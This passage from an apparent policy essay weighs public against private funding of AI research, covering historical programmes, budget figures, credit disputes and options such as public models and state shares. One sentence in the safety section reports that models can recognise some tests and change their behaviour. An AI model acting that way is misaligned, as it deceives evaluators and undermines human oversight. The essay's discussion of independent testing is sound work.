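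This programme is evidence that public money can attract private money, as Mazzucato says, but also that it can draw that money in a poor direction. Expert systems were a reasonable choice in 1983, and companies chose them too, but today's chatbots did not come from them. A history that included only neural networks would make the government look better at choosing what to fund than it was.

Private money filled the gap most fully in extreme ultraviolet lithography. Japanese researchers, Bell Labs and American national laboratories worked on it in the 1980s and early 1990s. After the US government cut its support, Intel formed a consortium with other chip makers in 1997 and paid the national laboratories about $250 million to continue. The Dutch company ASML joined and spent about two more decades and billions of euros making the machines reliable enough for factories. Its customers also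 invested in the work. One company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan's government was a founding shareholder in TSMC.

Companies replaced public money most readily when they could already see a product. IBM wanted machines that took dictation, and Intel needed a way to keep shrinking its chips. No company had a comparable reason to fund neural networks in the 1970s. Nelson and Arrow would expect this, and it agrees with Gross, Sampat and Zhang's finding that other funders did not fully replace the military's support for university research in that decade. The delay may have held back AI, but we can't say by how much, because computers were also too slow for large neural networks until much later.

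### When the balance changed

Public money paid for most American AI research from the early 1960s until at least the 1990s, and Canadian public money was important in the 2000s. Companies contributed throughout, especially in speech, convolutional networks and chips. Funding shifted decisively towards companies in the years after the 2012 ImageNet result, because training larger models required more chips and data than most universities could afford, and companies now had products whose revenue could pay for them.

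An earlier edition of the AI Index found that academic groups released most of the important AI models until 2014. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, industry produced 87 of 95 notable models (91.6%). Academia produced one alone and five with companies, and other organisations produced the remaining two. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by criteria such as technical advances and citations, so the count is incomplete. The count also covers who built each model rather than who paid for the ideas in it.

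Developers now publish less of what they learn. They released 80 of the 95 models without the code used to train them, and several leading companies no longer disclose the size of their models or training data. University researchers therefore learn less from industry's work than they once learned from the transformer paper. This secrecy reduces the spillovers that might have justified a subsidy.

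Private spending now far exceeds public research budgets:

| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US private AI investment, from the 2026 AI Index | $285.9 billion | Quartz |
| US private AI investment, 2024 | More than $109 billion | CSIS |
| US federal non-defence AI research, fiscal year 2025 | About $3.3 billion | CSIS |
| US federal AI research, requested for fiscal year 2026 | $2.8 billion | National Science and Technology Council |
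| NSF's AI funding, requested for fiscal year 2026 | $655 million | NSF |

The private totals come from Quartz and CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, and the 2026 federal request comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026). The larger private total is about 100 times the federal request. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* puts the foundation's AI funding at $636 million in 2024, so the 2026 request would have raised it by only 3%.

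The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because private investment also pays for data centres, sales staff and shares in existing companies. If only 5% of the $285.9 billion went to research, that would still be about $14 billion, five times the federal request. But much of it would go to improving products, while NSF pays for more of the early work with no known use yet.

The federal totals are also uncertain. The 2026 request includes defence agencies but is smaller than CSIS's non-defence figure for 2025, probably in part because the two count different things. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* reports that NIH planned to spend $309 million on core AI research in 2025 and another $808 million on AI within other kinds of computing research. Its AI budget was therefore either $309 million or $1.12 billion, depending on whether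 the second amount is counted. DARPA, once the main funder of the field, planned $314 million for core AI.

Some new federal money is for using AI rather than studying it. Scientific American (2026) reports that the White House pledged $5 billion to promote AI in science while expecting overall research funding to fall in 2027.

In China, the state is a larger investor in AI. Quartz reports that private AI investment in China was $12.4 billion, while government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies since 2000. The American ratio of private to public money therefore doesn't hold in every country.

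Mazzucato can reasonably say that businesses followed the state into neural networks, because companies spent on them at scale only after decades of mostly public research with uncertain results. Her claim fits the period after 2012 less well, because Google and OpenAI's backers took large risks on research that today's AI also depends on. That research might have failed, and taxpayers would not have borne most of the loss.

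### Credit for AI's own discoveries

AI systems now produce research, which has led to new disputes about credit. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a consistent mathematical theory in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who checked whether the theorem proved was the one OpenAI had announced. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, published that November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that the original formal theorem was slightly too weak, but that the proof passed the stronger tests they devised. They also found that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited".

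The missing credit was owed to researchers. Douglas and colleagues did not discuss who had funded the earlier work, so their finding is not direct evidence for Mazzucato's claim that the state goes unrecognised. Another credit dispute arose that autumn. Mills (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, that OpenAI had denied any ties between other research and its solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

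Failing to credit researchers properly can also hide who funded them. Fleming and colleagues traced federal support partly through the papers that patents cite. If an AI system draws on a publicly funded paper and the published result does not cite it, a study like theirs will miss both the researcher and the agency that funded the work.

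## What the argument implies for public funding of AI research

People use the history of public research to argue for at least four AI policies. The history supports some of them better than others, and each also depends on an assumption that past successes can't establish.

| Policy | Closest precedent | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fund basic AI research | Decades of grants for neural networks | Companies still leave valuable questions unstudied |
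| Give researchers computing power | DARPA's payments for university researchers' prototype chips | A shortage of computing is what holds useful research back |
| Build public AI models | GPS | Existing models lack something the public needs, and a public body can supply it and keep it current |
| Attach conditions or ownership claims to AI companies | Taiwan's stake in TSMC | The public would gain more than it does through tax, and officials can bargain well and still regulate fairly |

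### Basic research

Public research has paid off well on average, which is a good reason to keep funding it. But companies now spend far more on AI than government agencies do, so a new grant is more likely to pay for something a company would have done anyway. Agencies may also compete with companies for the same researchers. If an agency spends more on AI while the number of able researchers stays the same, part of the money will go into higher salaries.

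The case for public funding is strongest for work that no product depends on, for training new researchers, and for results that anyone may use. Open results have become more valuable as companies have published less.

The US government may soon fund less of this work. The National Science Foundation received $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, and the administration requested only about $4 billion for 2027. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 32 to 28 in May 2026 for a bill that would give the foundation $7 billion. The universities' association AAU calculates that $736 million of the bill's $1.75 billion cut would come from research. Congress rejected similar cuts for 2026, according to Scientific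 American, so it may settle on a higher figure.

These totals cover every science. Given the history, it would be a mistake for the government to protect the AI part and cut the rest, because protecting only computer science would have missed research that AI drew on. David Rumelhart, who helped make backpropagation popular, was a psychologist, and reinforcement learning grew partly out of a theory about brain cells.

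### Safety research and independent testing

Companies have weak incentives to fund openly shared safety research, because rivals get much of the benefit. Any rival can use a published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, for example. Companies still have some reason to do this research, because they need safe products and a good reputation, and the leading companies do publish some of it.

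A company can pay an outsider to test its model, but a tester who hopes for more work from the company has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many risky ones.

Testing is also becoming harder. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a report for the progressive British think tank IPPR, Powell and Jung (2026) cite evidence that models can recognise some tests and change their behaviour. Standard tests can also underestimate what a model can do.

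Governments and charities pay for much of the independent work. Britain set up a £100 million taskforce in 2023 that has since become the AI Security Institute, with a budget of about £66 million a year. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Contributors included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and CIFAR, the Canadian charity that had supported neural networks when few others would. In the United States, the non-profit METR tests leading models and relies on donations instead of fees from their developers.

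NSF has also funded safety research. Its programme on safe machine learning made its first grants, worth $10.9 million, in 2023, with part of the money coming from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Kealey could fairly cite this as philanthropy supplying what companies neglect. However, much of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Charitable funding is therefore not always independent of AI companies, and the field could lose funding if one large donor changes its mind.

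Powell and Jung would require independent experts to audit high-risk AI products, which would create a market for testing. Companies would pay for the audits, but a conflict of interest would remain if they could choose their own auditors. Public money would still be useful for developing better tests, because any auditor could use them.

### Computing power for researchers

Many university researchers can't afford the chips they need to study large models. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF started as a pilot in January 2024, gives them access to computing, data and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners.

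In September 2026 NSF announced a $35 million award for a centre in San Diego to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. That is $7 million a year for five years, which will pay for coordination, a website and help for users, but not for many new chips. In 2023 a federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the whole resource. NSF has also started a $100 million programme for regional AI centres, initially ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

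Companies supply part of what NAIRR offers. When the pilot began, Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud computing. These gifts add to a small public budget, but the companies can stop giving, and they benefit when researchers get used to their products.

The number of users is evidence of demand, but free computing would attract applicants even if it did little for their research. NSF could learn more about whether access helps research by comparing teams that narrowly won it with teams that narrowly missed it, as Azoulay and colleagues did with medical grants.

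In 2025 the European Commission proposed a much larger project, a €20 billion fund to help build up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Its call for interest that April drew 76 responses from 16 countries. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing body so that it could support the plan. Private partners are supposed to pay most of the cost. The project has not produced any research results yet.

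The main risk is that governments buy more computing than researchers and companies can use. If a gigafactory spends €3 billion on chips that stay useful for five years, the chips lose €600 million in value each year, even if no one uses them. Powell and Jung complain that European governments have been much more ambitious about expanding their AI industries than about deciding what they want from those industries.

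### The Genesis Mission

In *The Common Good Economy*, Mazzucato suggests public missions to guide AI in fields such as health care, climate action and democratic participation. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's own Genesis Mission, which the president launched in November 2025, aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy leads it, and *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several other agencies are contributing.

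Doubling scientific productivity in ten years means raising it by about 7% a year, but there is no generally accepted way to measure it. If officials count papers, AI could help researchers meet the target without learning much more. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared economic growth with the number of researchers and estimated in 2020 that US research productivity was halving about every 13 years. By that measure, the mission would have to reverse a long decline.

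The Genesis Mission is still too new to judge. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the first year's portfolio contained 297 projects, but the department announced the first of them only in July 2026. In October it added 12 larger awards totalling $159 million, an average of about $13 million. One project will simulate a fusion device, and another will design chemical processes for extracting rare-earth elements. Most of this work applies AI to other fields, so it does little to fill gaps in research on AI itself.

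The department's budget request for 2027 depends heavily on one new office. The figures come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and include the cost of buying commercial AI tools:

| AI spending | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New office for AI and quantum technology | None | None | $1,200 million |
| Rest of the department | $769 million | $889 million | $769 million |
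| Total | $769 million | $889 million | $1,969 million |

The total would more than double, while AI spending in the rest of the department would fall by 13%. The Department of Energy also asked for $1.1 billion less for its Office of Science, a major funder of American physics. That cut is almost as large as the amount the new office would receive. Part of the cut may be a transfer, because the new office would help run the national laboratories' supercomputers. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it. But FedScoop reported that the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said Genesis needs "a lot more" money, so it is likely to keep competing with other research for funding.

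If Genesis takes money from research chosen by scientists, it will test whether officials can choose better. Evidence from earlier programmes gives little reason to expect that they can. A good test would also require tracking the projects that lost funding, which government departments seldom do.

### Public models

In its white paper *Public AI*, the Public AI Network (2024) argues that governments should build AI systems themselves, as they built libraries and roads. Everyone should have access to these systems for free or at cost. The public should control their development, and stable funding should keep them available permanently. The network argues that regulation can slow companies down but can't give people an alternative. A good public option would also put pressure on companies' prices and standards.

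GPS is an encouraging precedent for a public AI model because companies built many products on its free signal. But a GPS satellite works for well over a decade, while an AI model can fall behind within months. No company offered anything similar to GPS when the Pentagon built it, but several companies already let people download capable AI models for free. A public model therefore has to offer something those models lack.

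Switzerland's federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open AI model, in September 2025. Companies that give away a model usually keep its training data secret, but the Apertus team published its data sources and methods. Researchers can therefore check whether the model solved a problem or had already seen the answer in training. The data covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has too few speakers to interest most companies.

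The larger version of Apertus did about as well on general tests as a Meta model of the same size released more than a year earlier. Its developers estimate that the main training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, or roughly $18 million if renting a chip costs $2 an hour, before counting salaries and failed attempts. A small, rich country can easily afford that, but it would need to spend much more, and keep spending it, to compete with the best commercial models.

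Wide public access would add running costs. If ten million people each asked ten questions a day, at a tenth of a cent per question, the bill would be about $37 million a year, twice the estimated cost of training.

Critics can reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay for a model that lags behind free ones. Powell and Jung accept the lag and suggest that European countries wait to see which advances prove valuable, then find a cheaper way to reproduce them. This makes sense for uses that don't require the best model, such as sorting documents, but much less if the aim is to lead the field.

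Independence is another reason to build a public model. In *Who owns the future?*, Darling describes how American export controls on Anthropic briefly cut off users worldwide from its most capable models. A government that can run a model on its own computers has some protection against such a cutoff. It could get much of the same protection by downloading a company's free model, but would still depend on companies for the next version.

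Governments can also pay somebody else to build open models. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million, $75 million of it from NSF, to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to develop fully open models for scientists. This avoids creating a new public agency, and NSF can move the money elsewhere if the models turn out badly.

### Conditions on AI companies

Mazzucato wants governments to write conditions into AI research funding, purchasing and regulation. She suggests that public institutions could keep a share of the value through equity, licences or public ownership of data.

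Public ownership of data is the most practical of these, because no one has to work out how much credit the state deserves for AI. If a government holds health records or scientific data that a company needs, it can negotiate a price or a condition before granting access. The Genesis Mission is an early opportunity to do this, since it will open federal scientific data to joint work with companies. The president's order requires the department to set rules on who will own and license the resulting inventions. Health records would also need strong privacy protection, which a government eager for revenue might neglect.

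Powell and Jung propose that governments buy results, such as fewer hospital admissions, instead of software licences. They found that only 15% of AI applications address a specific problem in a specific industry, while the rest improve general processes. In health care, they found far more companies working on treatment than on prevention. Their proposals draw on Mazzucato's work, and they thank her colleague Rainer Kattel for advice, so their agreement with her is not independent support for her argument.

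The 15% figure is weak evidence that markets neglect important needs, because hospitals can use general-purpose tools too. The finding on prevention is more persuasive. Hospitals and insurers pay for treatment, but few customers pay to keep people from falling ill. A contract that rewarded prevention could create demand. It would need a comparison group, because admissions also fall after a mild winter and the government would otherwise pay a company for a drop it did not cause.

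Mazzucato also worries about how AI companies will make money. In an article for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Resisting digital feudalism*, she warns about "algorithmic attention rents". A rent here is income from controlling access to something rather than producing it. A search engine or social network first attracts users by showing them what they want. Once users depend on it, the company can show them more advertisements and addictive content, and charge businesses to be seen. Mazzucato thinks AI could make this worse, and wants companies to disclose how their algorithms direct people's attention.

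OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, so the incentive she describes is real. An advertisement beside an answer is not evidence that the company changed the answer, but users can't easily check, which is a good argument for disclosure. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on who paid for the early research. A company that never benefited from public money could exploit its users in the same way and should face the same rules.

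She also supports EuroStack, a proposal for European cloud computing, chips, AI and data that Europe would govern as public goods. Its advocates put the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. Such projects require considerable technical skill, but in the same article Mazzucato says the state has lost expertise to higher private salaries and decades of outsourcing. Powell and Jung would place engineers in schools, hospitals and local councils to learn what works before the government commits large sums. Building that expertise first seems wiser than negotiating complicated contracts without it.

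### Public stakes in AI companies

Britain has started buying shares in AI companies through its £500 million Sovereign AI fund, launched in April 2026. The government announced the fund's fifth equity investment that July in *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. The fund also offers time on public supercomputers, and six start-ups received it in the first round, according to National Technology's *UK government launches £500m Sovereign AI fund*.

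Darling's organisation, The New Contract, used freedom of information requests to show that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, among the recipients. The requests also showed that the government had attached no conditions to the investments. Darling concludes that the state cannot stop the companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to a large technology company.

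That conclusion goes too far, because a 2021 law lets British ministers block takeovers that threaten national security, including in AI. A US-owned company may also employ British researchers and pay tax in Britain. But the finding is awkward for the fund's aims. In *Sovereign AI Fund*, a minister's answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the fund should help companies "remain anchored in the UK" but not seek total self-sufficiency. If the government wants companies to stay, it should ask them for a commitment before it invests.

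Several governments already own shares in leading AI developers. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI, the state funds of Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic, and France's public investment bank owns shares in Mistral. Qatar and Singapore will share in any gains from their investments, although they paid for very little of the early research. The United States paid for much of that research without getting shares in return.

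A government can therefore share in AI's profits without proving that it deserves credit, by investing at the market price and taking the same risks as other investors. Powell and Jung favour public funds that invest this way and could pay dividends to citizens or help workers who lose their jobs to AI. These funds would work partly as insurance, because they would grow most if AI companies came to earn a much larger share of national income. In 2025, Anthropic discussed public wealth funds among possible responses to AI.

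Darling reports that others, including Senator Bernie Sanders, have proposed public ownership of up to 50% of leading AI companies to start a wealth fund for all Americans. If the companies were worth $2 trillion, a 50% stake would be worth $1 trillion, and a fund that paid out 4% of that each year would give each of 340 million Americans about $118 a year. A 5% stake would give them about $12. The payments would become substantial only if the companies became many times more valuable.

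If the government took the shares without paying for them, existing owners would lose half their investment. That would need a strong moral argument, and the history of AI funding does not justify taking 50%. Companies and their investors also took large risks, especially after 2012.

*The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, goes further and argues that the public should own AI because the public built it. Its broader point is that AI companies trained their models on "the collective work of humanity". That is a serious claim, but the people who contributed to the training data include writers in India and Brazil as well as American taxpayers, and those writers would gain nothing if the US government took over OpenAI.

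Jacobin makes a stronger argument that if taxpayers rescue collapsing AI companies, the public should get ownership in return. The government would be providing new money when private investors would not, so it could set the terms in advance. It did this in 2008, when it took almost 80% of the insurer AIG, and it later sold its holdings at a profit. The AIG case supports taking shares in a rescue, but not keeping them permanently.

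Private investors have offered AI companies plenty of money, so most large developers do not need a public investor. Public ownership also gives officials a reason to regulate gently. Suppose the government owns 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and a safety rule would delay a product and reduce the company's value by 5%. The government's accounts would show a $5 billion loss on its stake but no gain from the accidents the rule prevented.

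Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks small government stakes in AI developers could still be worthwhile if a separate fund held them, with limited voting rights and strict barriers between the fund and the regulators. He would also rule out taxpayer bailouts of unprofitable companies. The barriers would help with ordinary officials but would be weaker against a president or prime minister who controlled both the fund and the regulators. Owning the same small share of every large developer would remove the reason to favour one over its rivals, though the government would still profit from regulating the whole industry leniently.
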